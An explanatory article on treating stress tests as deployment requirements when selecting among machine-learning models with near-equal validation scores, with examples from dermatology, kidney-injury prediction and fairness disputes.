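# Stress tests as deployment requirements in choosing machine-learning models

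## Validation, near-equal models and stress tests

A machine-learning model is a function that a computer fits to examples, such as photographs of skin labelled with diagnoses. Before use, developers usually score the model on held-out examples, which they kept out of the fitting. If they trained several models, they keep the one with the best score. That score leaves out much of what they may want, such as whether the model can also read photographs from a camera that a clinic has not bought yet. A stress test measures one such requirement directly. If passing the test is a condition of deployment, developers reject any model that fails it, however high its score on the held-out examples. This practice matters most when training can produce many models that score almost the same but behave differently in use.

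### What a validation score guarantees

A pipeline is the whole procedure that trains a model, validates it and returns it. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026), a study of financial forecasting, lists the pipeline's parts as the data, the preprocessing, the class of functions to search, the optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the model's parameters) and the validation protocol. The pipeline also includes the seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training, such as a neural network's initial weights and the order in which it receives the examples. If a developer changes only the seed, the pipeline will usually return a different model.

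The examples come from a training distribution P over pairs (X, Y) of an input and its correct label. A loss function L(f(X), Y) measures model f's error on one pair; for a classifier, the simplest choice is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The expected loss, E[L(f(X), Y)], is the average loss over P. Developers have only a sample from P, so they can estimate the expected loss but not compute it. In ordinary validation, they set aside a random part of the data, train on the rest, and average the loss over the part they set aside.

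The average loss on the held-out pairs is an unbiased estimate of the expected loss if the pairs are independent draws from P and nobody has used them to shape or pick the model. Its typical error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of pairs. A classifier that labels 90% of 10,000 held-out images correctly has a standard error of 0.3 percentage points, so its accuracy on future images from the same distribution very probably lies between 89.4% and 90.6%. The statistician Leo Breiman (2001), who urged his colleagues to judge models by their predictive accuracy, noted that the theory's only assumption about the data is that they are independent draws from a single unknown distribution.

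The guarantee covers only average performance, which can hide failures on small groups. If one patient in a hundred belongs to some group, a model that errs on every member of the group loses only one percentage point of accuracy. The guarantee also no longer holds under a shift, a difference between the distribution a model was trained on and the one it is later used on. Inputs with zero probability under P don't affect the expected loss, so a model could mislabel every photograph from an unfamiliar camera without changing its expected loss under P.

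### Many models, one score

The near-equal set of a pipeline contains the models whose validation score lies within a stated tolerance of the best. Statisticians know a close relative of it as the Rashomon set, after Kurosawa's film in which four witnesses give different accounts of one event. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define it for a class of models F, a reference model f_ref and a tolerance ε:

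R(ε) = { f in F : E L(f, Z) ≤ E L(f_ref, Z) + ε }

Here Z stands for an input together with its label. The reference does not have to be a trained model; it can be, for example, a flowchart that an emergency room already uses. The expected loss cannot be computed directly, so a working version must use a measured loss instead, and *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) uses the error on a test set. The choice of ε depends on the application, and there is no formula for it. A sensible minimum is the noise in the validation score, because a developer has no grounds for treating one model as better than another when their scores differ by less than that.

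Sets of near-equal models can be large even in small problems. In Breiman's simplest example, a linear regression uses five of thirty variables, which can be chosen in about 140,000 ways. Many of the resulting equations usually come within 1% of the lowest error but imply different conclusions about which variables matter. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on simple three-dimensional data, from different random starting weights, and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

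Researchers disagree somewhat about why there are so many near-equal models. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) traces the effect to noise in the world, and adds that it may not exist to the same extent in problems without noise. If so, better prediction should go with fewer rival models. D'Amour (2021), in *Revisiting Rashomon*, reports the opposite from image recognition and language processing, where accuracy improved through searching ever more complex families of functions, and there turned out to be many more ways to do well on a test set than expected. Noise cannot be the whole explanation, because two functions that agree wherever P puts probability and disagree everywhere else have the same expected loss even without noise, and a flexible family contains many such pairs.

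Developers worry that a pipeline could return many models that perform almost equally well in validation but behave differently outside the training distribution. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2022; preprint 2020) gave this problem its current name, underspecification. *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) describes it as a gap between the requirements practitioners have in mind and those the pipeline enforces. An arbitrary choice, such as the random seed, may determine whether a model meets the requirements the pipeline does not enforce, as their experiments with retrained models found in several fields.

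Predictive multiplicity is a related idea. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), a literature review, uses the term for conflicting predictions from models in the same Rashomon set, as when one model grants an applicant a loan that an equally accurate model refuses. *Same Error, Different Function* raises the question of how large such disagreement can get. Two classifiers with 5% error each can disagree on at most 10% of ordinary cases, because at least one of them is wrong whenever their labels differ. These error rates set no comparable limit on disagreement over cases from another distribution. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) suggests that the degree of multiplicity gives insight into underspecification. High multiplicity does indicate that the data leave much undetermined, but low multiplicity on ordinary data is weaker evidence of the contrary, since models that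 agree on nearly every familiar photograph may still disagree on photographs from a new camera.

### An epidemic in its early days

In the preprint, D'Amour and colleagues illustrate underspecification with a simple textbook model of an epidemic. A population of N people contains S who can still catch the disease and I who have it. The model has two parameters: β, the number of people an infected person would infect per day if everyone were susceptible, and D, the average length of an infection in days.

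dS/dt = −β S I / N

dI/dt = β S I / N − I / D

At the start of the epidemic almost everyone is susceptible, so S / N is close to 1 and the second equation reduces to dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D) I. The number of infected people then grows as I(0) e^((β − 1/D)t), which depends on β and D only through the difference β − 1/D. Early case counts can therefore determine this growth rate quite precisely without determining β and D individually.

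Suppose a city of one million has 10 cases, and infections grow at a rate of 0.2 per day. That growth rate fits an infection that lasts two days with β = 0.7, five days with β = 0.4, or ten days with β = 0.3. All three pairs give about 545 infected people on day 20, with differences of less than 1%. Infections peak when S / N has fallen to 1/(βD), at which point the infected share of the population is 1 − (1 + ln βD)/(βD). For the three pairs, that share is 4.5%, 15% and 30%, or roughly 45,000, 153,000 and 300,000 people infected at once.

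Ordinary validation cannot distinguish between the pairs, because they all predict a random handful of held-out days from the first twenty equally well. A fitting routine that starts from a guess and reduces the error step by step will stop somewhere along the line of equally good pairs. Where it stops depends on the guess, much as the result of training a neural network depends on the seed. More early counts would only make the estimate of the growth rate more precise. Choosing between the pairs requires another kind of information, such as a clinical study of how long patients stay infectious, which fixes D and therefore β.

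### When the best score is itself the problem

Models also fail in use because of structural conflicts, which have nothing to do with ties. In a structural conflict, a model can reach the best validation score only by relying on something that will fail in use. D'Amour and colleagues give an example from dermatology, where doctors often mark the skin beside a suspicious mole in violet surgical ink. If the marked moles in a collection of photographs are more often cancerous, a model that uses the ink as a clue will outscore one that ignores it, even on the held-out photographs. In a clinic that marks moles for other reasons, the model that uses the ink will produce false alarms.

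*Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) measured how ink markings affected a neural network approved as a medical device in Europe. The investigators photographed the same 130 moles, 107 benign and 23 cancerous, with and without ink. Specificity, the share of benign moles that the network correctly cleared, fell from 84.1% without ink to 45.8% with it, and false alarms rose from 17 to 58. When the investigators cropped the ink out of the pictures, specificity reached 97.2%, with 3 false alarms. They suggest that marked moles may have been common among the melanomas in the network's more than 120,000 training images. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by retraining. Whether this is a structural conflict in the strict sense depends on whether the ink provided any information that the mole itself did not.

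*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates objects with a shape, which determines the label, and a colour, which agrees with the label with probability p in training and 1 − p after a distribution shift. At p = 0.98, a model trained in the ordinary way relies on colour. Its accuracy is close to 99% on the training distribution but falls to about 14% after the shift, while a predictor that uses only shape stays near 85% on both. Selecting among the top scorers on the training distribution would not find the shape-only predictor, because it scores about 14 points below them.

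The conflict disappears if the core features are informative enough. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) studies tasks in which the core features determine the label perfectly in the training set and the spurious ones only imperfectly. A model can then reach the best score without using the spurious features. Training may still produce a model that relies on them, because the core features are harder to learn, but the developer can look for a better model that relies on the core features.

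A measure from Fisher and colleagues could distinguish the two situations. They scramble one variable so that it carries no information about the label, then divide the model's expected loss after scrambling by its loss before. A ratio of 1 means that the model does not rely on the variable, and a ratio of 2 means that its loss doubles. They look for the lowest and highest ratios across the Rashomon set. With ink as the variable, a lowest ratio of 1 would mean that some near-equal model does not rely on it, whereas a lowest ratio well above 1 would mean that every near-equal model does. Fisher and colleagues left computing this range for neural networks as an open problem. The range also depends on ε. The near-equal set excludes the shape-only predictor at a tolerance of one point but includes it at fifteen, so whether a developer faces a conflict depends partly on how much accuracy they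 will give up.

What a developer should do next depends on which of the two problems is present. Under underspecification, one of the models with near-equal validation scores may already behave well, and the developer can choose it without lowering the validation score. Under structural conflict, all the equally accurate models share the fault, so choosing among them cannot help. The developer has to change the data (by cropping out the ink, for instance), change the training objective, or accept a lower score. Many pipelines probably have both problems.

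Breiman's remedy for having many near-equal models was to average them instead of choosing one. D'Amour doubts that this fully addresses the problem, and compares it to averaging contradictory causal explanations that fit the same data, which rarely yields the right one. He reports that averaging can improve behaviour on stress tests, but that when the individual models vary widely, the average can do worse than the best of them.

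### Stress tests and the comparison of rankings

To choose among near-equal models, a developer needs a measurement on which they differ. A requirement is an explicit statement of how a model must behave in its intended use, and a stress test is an evaluation on deliberately chosen inputs that can reveal a violation of it. In the work that D'Amour describes, the inputs included pixelated photographs, sentences with a pronoun's gender changed, and medical records with the time of day altered. The developer sets a threshold, the score a model must reach to pass, and the near-equal models that pass every test form the acceptable set. A test can separate two models only if they behave differently on its inputs. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) builds on this to define a minimal stress test for choosing between two given models.

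All this would be unnecessary if the model with the best validation score also tended to do best on the stress test. Spearman's rank correlation measures how far that is so. It compares the order in which two scores put the same models, and runs from 1 for identical orders, through 0 for no tendency either way, to −1 for exactly opposite ones. With n models and no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

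where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Take five invented models from one pipeline, with their accuracy in per cent:

| Model | Validation | Rank | Stress test | Rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 91.4 | 1 | 62 | 4 | 9 |
| B | 91.3 | 2 | 71 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 91.2 | 3 | 58 | 5 | 4 |
| D | 91.1 | 4 | 69 | 2 | 4 |
| E | 91.0 | 5 | 66 | 3 | 4 |

The squared differences add up to 22, so ρ = 1 − 132/120 = −0.1. Validation rank barely predicts stress-test rank here. A developer who picks model A for its validation score gains a tenth of a point over B on ordinary images but loses nine points on the stressed ones.

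The coefficient ignores the size of the gaps between scores. It would still be −0.1 if the stress-test scores ran from 70.1 to 70.5 in the same order, and then the choice of model would hardly matter, so a reader also needs the spread of the scores. With only five models, a coefficient of 0.9 or more in either direction would turn up by chance about once in twelve trials even if the two orders were unrelated.

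## Writing a deployment requirement as a measurable test

In the example of the five invented models, a threshold of 65% on the stress test would reject A and C and leave B, D and E. Before applying such a threshold, evaluators have to decide what the model must do, which inputs to test it on, how to score its answers, and what score is good enough. A mistake in any of these decisions can let through a model that violates the requirement.

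### Stating the requirement

The requirement "the model should work on new cameras" cannot be tested as written, because almost any result is compatible with it. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020) use "contract" to mean what a user trusts a model to do, and argue that the contract must be explicit. They also tie each contract to a context. For example, a medical classifier can do well on samples like its training data and badly on samples with rarer features, even though the contract appears to be the same. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour and colleagues build on this idea and ask for contracts that stress tests can falsify.

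*Trust in AI* (2022) gives a formal version, in which a contract has three parts:

C = (P_con(X), {T_con}, S_con)

P_con(X) is the distribution of inputs that the contract covers, {T_con} is the set of tasks, and S_con is a function that returns 1 if the model succeeds on those tasks and inputs and 0 if it fails. For the camera requirement, P_con(X) might cover photographs of moles that a clinic's staff take with any of four named cameras. The task is to label each mole as melanoma or benign. S_con could return 1 if the model correctly labels at least 90% of the melanomas and at least 70% of the benign moles, so a single batch of photographs can show a violation.

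People often cannot fill in all three parts. *Trust in AI* mentions contracts whose inputs or tasks are vague, and contracts for which nobody has samples before deployment. For example, a clinic cannot take pictures with a camera that is not yet on sale. It has to test on stand-ins, such as pictures from existing cameras that differ from the training cameras about as much as it expects future cameras to.

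Official guidelines can supply a starting point. Jacovi and colleagues suggest that each of the European Commission's requirements for trustworthy AI can specify a useful contract. But to test a requirement like "avoid unfair bias", which is on the Commission's list, a tester also needs to know which people and decisions it covers and how large a difference counts as unfair.

### Choosing the inputs

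D'Amour and colleagues sort stress tests into stratified, shifted and contrastive evaluations. A stratified test uses the ordinary held-out data D, but splits it by some feature A, such as skin tone or hospital:

D_a = { (x_i, y_i) in D : A_i = a }

The tester computes the same metric on each D_a and compares the results. This exposes failures on small groups that an overall average can hide. It needs no new data, only a record of A. It cannot expose failures in unrecorded groups or on kinds of input missing from D. Small groups also give noisy scores. For 100 photographs and an accuracy near 90%, the standard error is 3 percentage points.

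If the rule limits only the gap between groups, a developer can pass by making the model worse for the group it serves best. Lopez-Paz, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2022) warn in *Measuring and signing fairness as performance under multiple stakeholder distributions* that system creators can silence complaints about unequal error rates this way. Requiring a minimum score for every group prevents this.

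A shifted test scores the model on a distribution P′ that differs from P in a stated way:

E[L(f(X), Y)], with (X, Y) drawn from P′

One way to make P′ is to apply a transformation T, such as pixelation, to every existing photograph, so that (x, y) becomes (T(x), y). This isolates one change but may produce pictures unlike any a clinic would take. Another way is to collect new data with a different instrument or procedure, such as a different camera. The new photographs are realistic, but the patients, lighting and staff probably change along with the camera, so any of these changes could have caused a low score.

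The labels can shift as well as the inputs. Lopez-Paz and colleagues discuss a tool that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, and imagine that its developers trained it on cases from one Florida county. Cases from other states would test it on a different distribution of inputs, P(X). If the training labels recorded new arrests, a test set whose labels record new offences would test it on a different relationship between inputs and labels, P(Y|X). The tool could do well on one of these tests and badly on the other.

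Because a shifted test reports an average, it can also miss changes that cancel out. Suppose a model reads 1,000 photographs of moles with and without ink, and the ink turns 50 correct labels into wrong ones and 50 wrong labels into correct ones. Its accuracy does not move, yet the ink decided its answer in 10% of cases. A contrastive test catches this, because it compares the model's outputs on matched versions of the same input:

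z_i = (T_1(x_i), …, T_k(x_i))

If none of the transformations should affect the label, the tester can report the share of matched sets in which the model's answers disagree. This calculation doesn't use the correct labels, so a model that calls every mole benign passes with no disagreements. A developer who imposes a contrastive test therefore also needs to test accuracy.

Sometimes the outputs in a matched set should differ, but only in one direction. In *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) used the records of 85,432 people in a US cancer database to predict whether patients would be alive ten years after treatment for prostate cancer. They surveyed clinicians to find out which features should consistently raise or lower the prediction. For example, clinicians expect that survival does not rise with the stage of the cancer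 if everything else about the patient stays the same. A neural network and a model built from decision trees, both trained on the same data, violated this expectation in quite different ways.

Their check used partial dependence, which sets the stage to a value s for every patient and averages the predictions:

PD(s) = (1/n) Σ f(s, x_i)

Here x_i stands for patient i's other features. The average can fall steadily while some individual predictions rise. If a higher stage lowers predicted survival by 10 points for three quarters of the patients and raises it by 10 points for the rest, the average falls by 5 points and the model passes. A stricter test would compare each patient's predictions across stages.

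Vallon and colleagues then trained the decision-tree model with the clinicians' expectations as constraints, and report that this did not compromise its performance. One would expect this result if the original fault came from underspecification rather than a structural conflict. They also acknowledge that requirements based on clinical experience may miss knowledge that only emerges from large volumes of data. A constraint of this kind would stop a model from learning a real exception to what clinicians expect.

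### A kidney-injury model and hospital routine

Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function that often affects hospital patients. Doctors diagnose it from a rise in creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove from the blood. D'Amour and colleagues examined a neural network that estimates every six hours how likely a patient is to develop the injury in the next 48 hours. The data came from the records of about 700,000 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs.

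Hospital records reflect both the patient's physiology and the hospital's routine. The creatinine level in a blood sample reflects physiology, but the time of the sample depends largely on ward rounds and staffing. Most patients have their creatinine measured in the morning as part of a broad panel of tests. Those who need closer monitoring often have extra samples taken at other times, with a smaller panel. A sample taken at an unusual hour with few other tests therefore suggests that a doctor was already concerned, and a model can use this pattern without learning anything about kidneys. Its predictions would then be less reliable in a hospital that orders tests on a different schedule.

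The model was required to rely on physiology and not on routine. To make this measurable, D'Amour and colleagues reasoned that such a model's predictions should stay the same if the routine changes and the physiology does not. They altered the test records in two ways. The time-of-day intervention shifted a patient's whole record by a fixed number of hours, so that a morning sample appeared to come from the afternoon or night, without changing any measured values. The lab-order intervention made the same shift and deleted all blood tests not directly relevant to diagnosing kidney injury.

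They applied both interventions to 15 models from one pipeline, trained with five seeds for each of three types of recurrent unit, the component that carries information from one time step to the next. They scored the models by normalized PRAUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, adjusted for how rare the injuries are. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of injuries that the model catches. The curve plots one against the other as the alarm's sensitivity changes. On unaltered records, the 15 models scored within about two points of each other, from 34.59 to 36.61.

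On the altered records, performance fell and scores varied more between models. For predictions between midnight and 6 a.m., the range of scores grew from 1.21 points on the original records to 1.64 after the time shift and 1.96 after both interventions. The widening is harder to see for the whole population, because the reported range on unaltered records is already larger than the ranges after the interventions. Individual predictions provide stronger evidence. D'Amour and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their seed and found one far more sensitive to the interventions. Many changes in risk were large enough to switch an alarm on or off, mostly at different times for the two models.

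This case contains all three kinds of test. Scoring the models on altered records is a shifted test, breaking the scores down by time of day is a stratified test, and tracking each patient's predicted risk across the alterations is a contrastive test. Only the contrastive test could show that the alterations changed predictions for different patients in two models with similar averages.

D'Amour and colleagues caution that neither factor is purely operational. Kidney function varies over the day, and the deleted blood tests contain real information about the patient's condition. A model that relied only on physiology might therefore also change its predictions under these interventions, so a drop in score does not prove that a model relied on the hospital's routine. Differences between models are easier to interpret, because all 15 lost the same information and any model whose score fell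 more than the others' had relied on it more.

Removing timestamps from the training data does not fully hide the time of day from the model. D'Amour and colleagues trained a version without them, and it scored 0.368 on ordinary validation (36.8 on the scale above), as good as the best of the 15. The time of day could still be predicted from this model with 85% accuracy, probably because the pattern of test orders is related to the hour. Removing a feature is therefore no substitute for testing whether the model still depends on it. D'Amour and colleagues report no stress-test score for this version, so it is unclear whether it meets the requirement any better.

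The study also sets no threshold, so it is not a deployment test. Its purpose was to show that models from one pipeline differ, and a comparison was enough for that. A hospital choosing among the 15 models would have to add a rule, for instance that moving a record by six hours may switch the alarm at no more than 1% of time points.

### Choosing the metric and the threshold

For a test to be valid, Jacovi and colleagues require that its metric represent the contract, so that a model passes if and only if it can keep the contract. Such a metric can be hard to find for fairness. Researchers have proposed several formal measures, each of which captures a different aspect of the social requirement, and no model can satisfy all of them.

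A dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, concerned this choice of metric. As Lopez-Paz and colleagues recount, the news organisation ProPublica reported in 2016 that Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to receive a higher-risk label. The developer replied that the tool met a different standard, that a given score should indicate the same likelihood of reoffending in every group. Lopez-Paz and colleagues complain that the debate paid little attention to which defendants the metrics covered, even though a tool that passed in one Florida county might fail in another state.

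Once the metric is fixed, the threshold determines how much failure the people affected have to accept. Suppose the clinic in the contract above sees 50 melanomas and 2,000 benign moles a year. A model that only just passes, flagging 90% of melanomas and clearing 70% of benign moles, will miss 5 cancers and send 600 healthy people for further examination. If the threshold for melanomas were 80%, it could miss 10. Whether 5 is acceptable depends on what happens to the missed patients, how the doctors would do without the model, and how many examinations the clinic can afford, so no statistical argument can settle it.

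Developers may prefer to limit how far a model's score drops between validation and the stress test. This limit alone can reject the better model. If the limit is 10 points, a model that scores 91% in validation and 80% on the stress test is rejected, while one that scores 70% on both is accepted. A limit on the drop therefore makes sense only with a minimum score.

For some kinds of error, the threshold should be zero. Lopez-Paz and colleagues allow a stress test to consist of a single example, and note that splitting a test of n examples into n single-example tests requires a correct answer on every one. They would consider a system unacceptable if it gave a non-human label to a photograph of one person, even though this would barely change its average error.

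The tester should set the threshold before seeing the results. Otherwise, a developer who already favoured model A in the invented example could choose 60%, and A would pass with its 62%. The threshold should also allow for sampling error, particularly when the test is small.

### Who sets the threshold

In most projects the developers own both the model and the data, so they also decide what counts as passing. Lopez-Paz and colleagues propose letting everyone with a stake in the system assemble a stress test, including ethics teams, activists, journalists, expert witnesses and the people the system judges. Each stakeholder collects examples that illustrate their interests and sets in advance the metric value the system must reach. The developer runs the tests, and the system must pass every test in a collection to pass the collection. Stakeholders may keep their examples private and return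 only a pass or a fail, which makes it harder to train a model to the test. Revealing individual mistakes, however, helps the developer correct them.

The scheme allows only real-world examples, because Lopez-Paz and colleagues fear that bad actors could otherwise craft inputs that produce whatever verdict they like. Their concern is reasonable, but the rule would exclude some of the most informative tests, such as the one using artificially altered records in the kidney-injury study. It would still allow the photographs of the same moles with and without surgical ink, because the investigators really drew on the skin. For many requirements, though, nobody can physically change one feature and keep the rest the same, so banning synthetic inputs leaves only tests in which several things change at once.

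Stakeholders may also set incompatible requirements. Suppose a patients' group and a hospital manager submit the same 100 photographs of borderline moles, and each demands 80% accuracy. The group labels them all "refer" and the manager labels them all "clear". The model's two accuracies always add up to 100%, so it cannot pass both tests. Lopez-Paz and colleagues expect such conflicts. They would list every result separately and let the stakeholders discuss what to do, because they think a single combined score would cut short a useful discussion. The discussion may lead to better training data, a different model, a narrower use for the system, or the conclusion that the task is unsuitable for machine learning.

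Listing the results separately keeps the disagreement visible, which averaging the two scores would not. But the hospital must eventually decide whether to use the model, and the proposal doesn't specify who makes that decision if discussion fails. If the hospital requires a pass on every test, each stakeholder has a veto, and one unreasonable test can block a useful system. If it doesn't, somebody has to decide which failures to tolerate, and that person in effect sets the thresholds, though under this scheme they must do so openly.

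### Recording the test

A later reader can judge a passing result only if they know what the test was. Lopez-Paz and colleagues want every claim of fairness to prompt the question "Fair under what examples, and collected by whom?", and the same question applies to any other requirement. A useful record would contain the contract, the source of the inputs, the metric, the threshold, who set it and why, and the date. The date matters because tests can become outdated as social norms change, and a clinic may buy cameras that its test did not cover.

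The record must also identify the exact model, because a pass does not carry over to another model from the same pipeline. Lopez-Paz and colleagues suggest using cryptographic signatures. The provider computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of the model's parameters and derives a private and a public key from it. The provider signs each prediction with the private key, and anyone with the public key can check the signature. A dishonest provider could still sign a new model's predictions with the old model's key, so Lopez-Paz and colleagues also suggest having independent experts reproduce the process under oath.

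Documents for such records already exist, though they are incomplete. Jacovi and colleagues looked for existing documentation and methods of analysis that could support each of the European Commission's requirements. They found both for reliability, including behavioural tests and contrast sets (collections of slightly altered examples), but neither for "fallback plan and general safety".

Medicine has its own reporting guidelines. D'Amour and colleagues cite TRIPOD (2015), which covers studies of clinical prediction models, and SPIRIT-AI (2020), which covers the protocols of clinical trials that involve AI. TRIPOD+AI replaced TRIPOD in 2024. These guidelines specify what researchers should disclose, which is a weaker demand than a deployment requirement. A study can follow its guideline fully and still describe a model that does badly on an important group of patients. A hospital that reads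 the study still has to decide what score is good enough.

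## How each added test narrows the set of acceptable models

When a hospital has decided what score is good enough on each test, it can run the tests on a batch of near-equal models and see which ones remain. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour and colleagues write F* for the near-equal set. If s_j(f) is model f's score on test j and τ_j is the threshold, the models that pass the test form its pass set:

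Pass_j = { f : s_j(f) ≥ τ_j }

After k tests, the acceptable set contains the near-equal models that belong to every pass set:

Acc_k = F* ∩ Pass_1 ∩ Pass_2 ∩ … ∩ Pass_k

Adding a test narrows the set of acceptable models from Acc_k to Acc_k ∩ Pass_(k+1), the models in Acc_k that also pass the new test. An added test can therefore remove models but never bring any back. The order of the tests doesn't affect which models survive, but it can greatly affect the cost of testing, because running cheap tests first leaves fewer models for expensive ones, such as a trial in which doctors work with each model's answers.

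*Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (Heilmann, Corbucci and Cerrato, 2026) adopts an earlier definition under which a model belongs to the near-equal set only if it comes close enough to a baseline model on every one of several measurements. A stress-test score could be one of these measurements. The set is never empty, because it always includes the baseline. But if the baseline misses half of all melanomas in photographs from a new camera, the rule admits other models that do the same. A fixed threshold on the stress test would exclude them all, including the baseline, at the risk of leaving the hospital with no model.

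### How much two tests leave

A test helps the hospital choose among near-equal models only if some pass and others fail. If all of them pass, the acceptable set stays the same, and if all of them fail, no model is left. The hospital should still run a test that every current model passes, because a model it trains next year may fail it.

How much a test helps also depends on which models earlier tests have removed. Suppose a developer has 50 nearly equal models, of which 20 (40%) pass one test and 15 (30%) pass another. If the two results are independent, the expected number that pass both is 50 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 6. The actual number varies by chance, but is between 3 and 9 in about 97% of cases.

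If every model that passes one test also passes the other, 15 models pass both. This could happen with tests on slightly and badly blurred photographs, where any model that copes with heavy blur also copes with light blur. The light-blur test then rules out no further models, and the developer could drop it.

Adding tests can also rule out every model. Suppose doctors often put both violet ink and a small ruler beside moles they find suspicious, and a model needs at least one of these clues to reach the top validation score. Some of the models with near-equal scores rely on the ink and others on the ruler. A test with the ink removed rejects the first group, and a test with the ruler removed rejects the second. Each requirement looks achievable on its own because some models meet it, but no model meets both.

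If a of n models pass one test and b pass another, at least a + b − n must pass both, so the pass sets can be disjoint only if a + b is no greater than n. If 35 and 30 of the 50 models passed, at least 15 would pass both, however the tests were related. With the smaller pass sets of 20 and 15, anywhere from 0 to 15 models could pass both. The developer can't tell how many do from the pass rates alone and has to record the results for each model.

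### Adding more tests

Even moderately easy tests can soon exhaust a batch of models if their results are independent. When each test passes half the models, a model passes all k of them with probability 1/2^k, and the chance that at least one of n independently trained models survives is

1 − (1 − 1/2^k)^n

| Tests | Share of models passing all | Expected survivors of 50 | Chance that any of 50 survives | Models needed for a 95% chance |
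|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 12.5 | almost 100% | 11 |
| 4 | 6.3% | 3.1 | 96% | 47 |
| 6 | 1.6% | 0.8 | 54% | 191 |
| 8 | 0.4% | 0.2 | 18% | 766 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.05 | 5% | 3,067 |

Each additional independent test that passes half the models roughly doubles the number that a developer must train. A few hundred training runs may be practical for a small classifier. Developers can train far fewer models if the tests are easier or overlap. Six independent tests that each pass 90% of models would leave about 27 of the 50, and six tests that all pass the same half would leave 25. Developers have to measure how strongly the results on different tests are correlated.

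Nobody can list all the members of F* for a large family of models. As Heilmann and colleagues describe, researchers usually approximate it by retraining from different random starting weights, discarding any model outside the tolerance, and repeating until they have as many as they want. A developer can also discard models that fail the stress tests. If 40% of near-equal models pass one test, 30% pass another, and the results are independent, about one in eight would pass both.

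### When no model is left

The acceptable set may be empty only because the developer trained too few models. Suppose that none of 50 independently trained models passes, and let q be the probability that a new model from the same pipeline would pass. The chance of 50 failures is (1 − q)^50, which equals 5% when q is about 5.8%. The 50 failures rule out, at 95% confidence, only pass rates above roughly 6%. At a 6% pass rate, another 50 models would include about three that pass, on average. To rule out pass rates above 1% at the same confidence, the developer would need 299 straight failures.

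This calculation requires the models to be independent draws from the pipeline. Fifty versions adapted from one large pretrained network all inherit what that network learned, so their failures may provide much less evidence than the failures of 50 independent models. The bound also applies only to models that the pipeline tends to return. There may be a good model with nearly equal performance that the training procedure almost never finds. More seeds will not help in that case, but a different optimizer might.

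Another possibility is that the requirements exclude each other. The developer can check how many models pass each test separately. If 20 of 50 models pass one test, 15 pass another and none passes both, the results are unlikely to be independent, because independent results would show no overlap less than once in 10,000 times. If only 3 models pass each test, independent results would show no overlap 83% of the time. In an extreme case no model could pass both tests, as with the patients' group and the manager who label the same photographs in opposite ways. The people who set the thresholds then have to change one of them.

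The remaining explanation is structural conflict, in which models that meet the requirement exist but score too low in validation to enter F*. Widening the tolerance ε can reveal this conflict, as with the shape-only predictor in the simulation with shapes and colours. But a pipeline that maximizes the validation score will rarely return such a model, so the developer probably has to change the objective or the data to get one.

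The spread of the failing scores can also help distinguish a structural conflict from underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues argue that under a structural conflict, identically trained models should show the same defects in use, whereas underspecification makes their defects differ. If the threshold is 70% and all 50 models score between 40% and 42%, another seed is unlikely to help, but it might if the scores range from 40% to 68%. Similar scores don't prove a structural conflict, because a pipeline may always produce models that rely on the same shortcut because it is easier to learn, even when an equally accurate model without it exists.

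When no model passes every test, developers sometimes require only most of the tests. Heilmann and colleagues define a version of this for federated learning, in which several clients, such as hospitals, train a shared model without pooling their records. Under their "t-agreement" rule, a model needs to meet the constraints for only a share t of the clients. With ten hospitals and t = 0.8, it may fail at two. This is easiest to defend when those two hospitals can use another model. The rule is harder to defend when the tests cover different requirements, because a model that misses melanomas could still be accepted if it passed tests on blur and lighting.

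### Why a weighted average can accept a failing model

Developers could instead combine all the test scores into one number and choose the model with the highest result. Suppose model V scores 95 on a camera test and 60 on an ink test, while model W scores 76 on both, and the threshold for each test is 70. With equal weights, V's average is 77.5 and W's is 76, so developers would choose V even though it fails the ink test. If they required models to pass both tests, only W would be acceptable.

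Changing the weights can reverse this choice, since W has the higher average when the ink test gets more than about 54% of the weight. But a weighted average still lets a high score on one test make up for a low score on another. A model that scores 100 on the camera test and 69 on the ink test will beat one that scores 70 on both unless the camera test gets less than about 3% of the weight, which is so little that there is hardly any reason to include that test.

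The same problem arises when an average combines places or groups. In federated learning, a central server typically takes a weighted average of the clients' results, and Heilmann and colleagues point out that a model can meet a constraint on this average while failing it at individual clients. For example, if a model is 50% accurate at a hospital with 2% of the patients and 91% accurate at the others, its average accuracy weighted by patients is 90.2%, which passes a 90% threshold.

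Thresholds treat scores of 69.9 and 70.1 differently despite the tiny gap, and ignore how far above the threshold a model scores. Requiring at least 70 on each of two tests rejects a model that scores 99 and 69 but accepts one that scores 70 and 70, which is hard to justify unless something really goes wrong below 70. Whether an average is appropriate depends on whether the people harmed by the low score benefit from the high one. If the scores are accuracy on two batches of photographs from the same clinic, the total number of errors may be what matters, and an average weighted by batch size measures it. But if the scores are for different cameras, a patient whose melanoma the model misses on one camera doesn't benefit from its accuracy on the other. Developers can also apply thresholds first, then use an average or the validation score to choose among the remaining models.

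### Building the requirement into training

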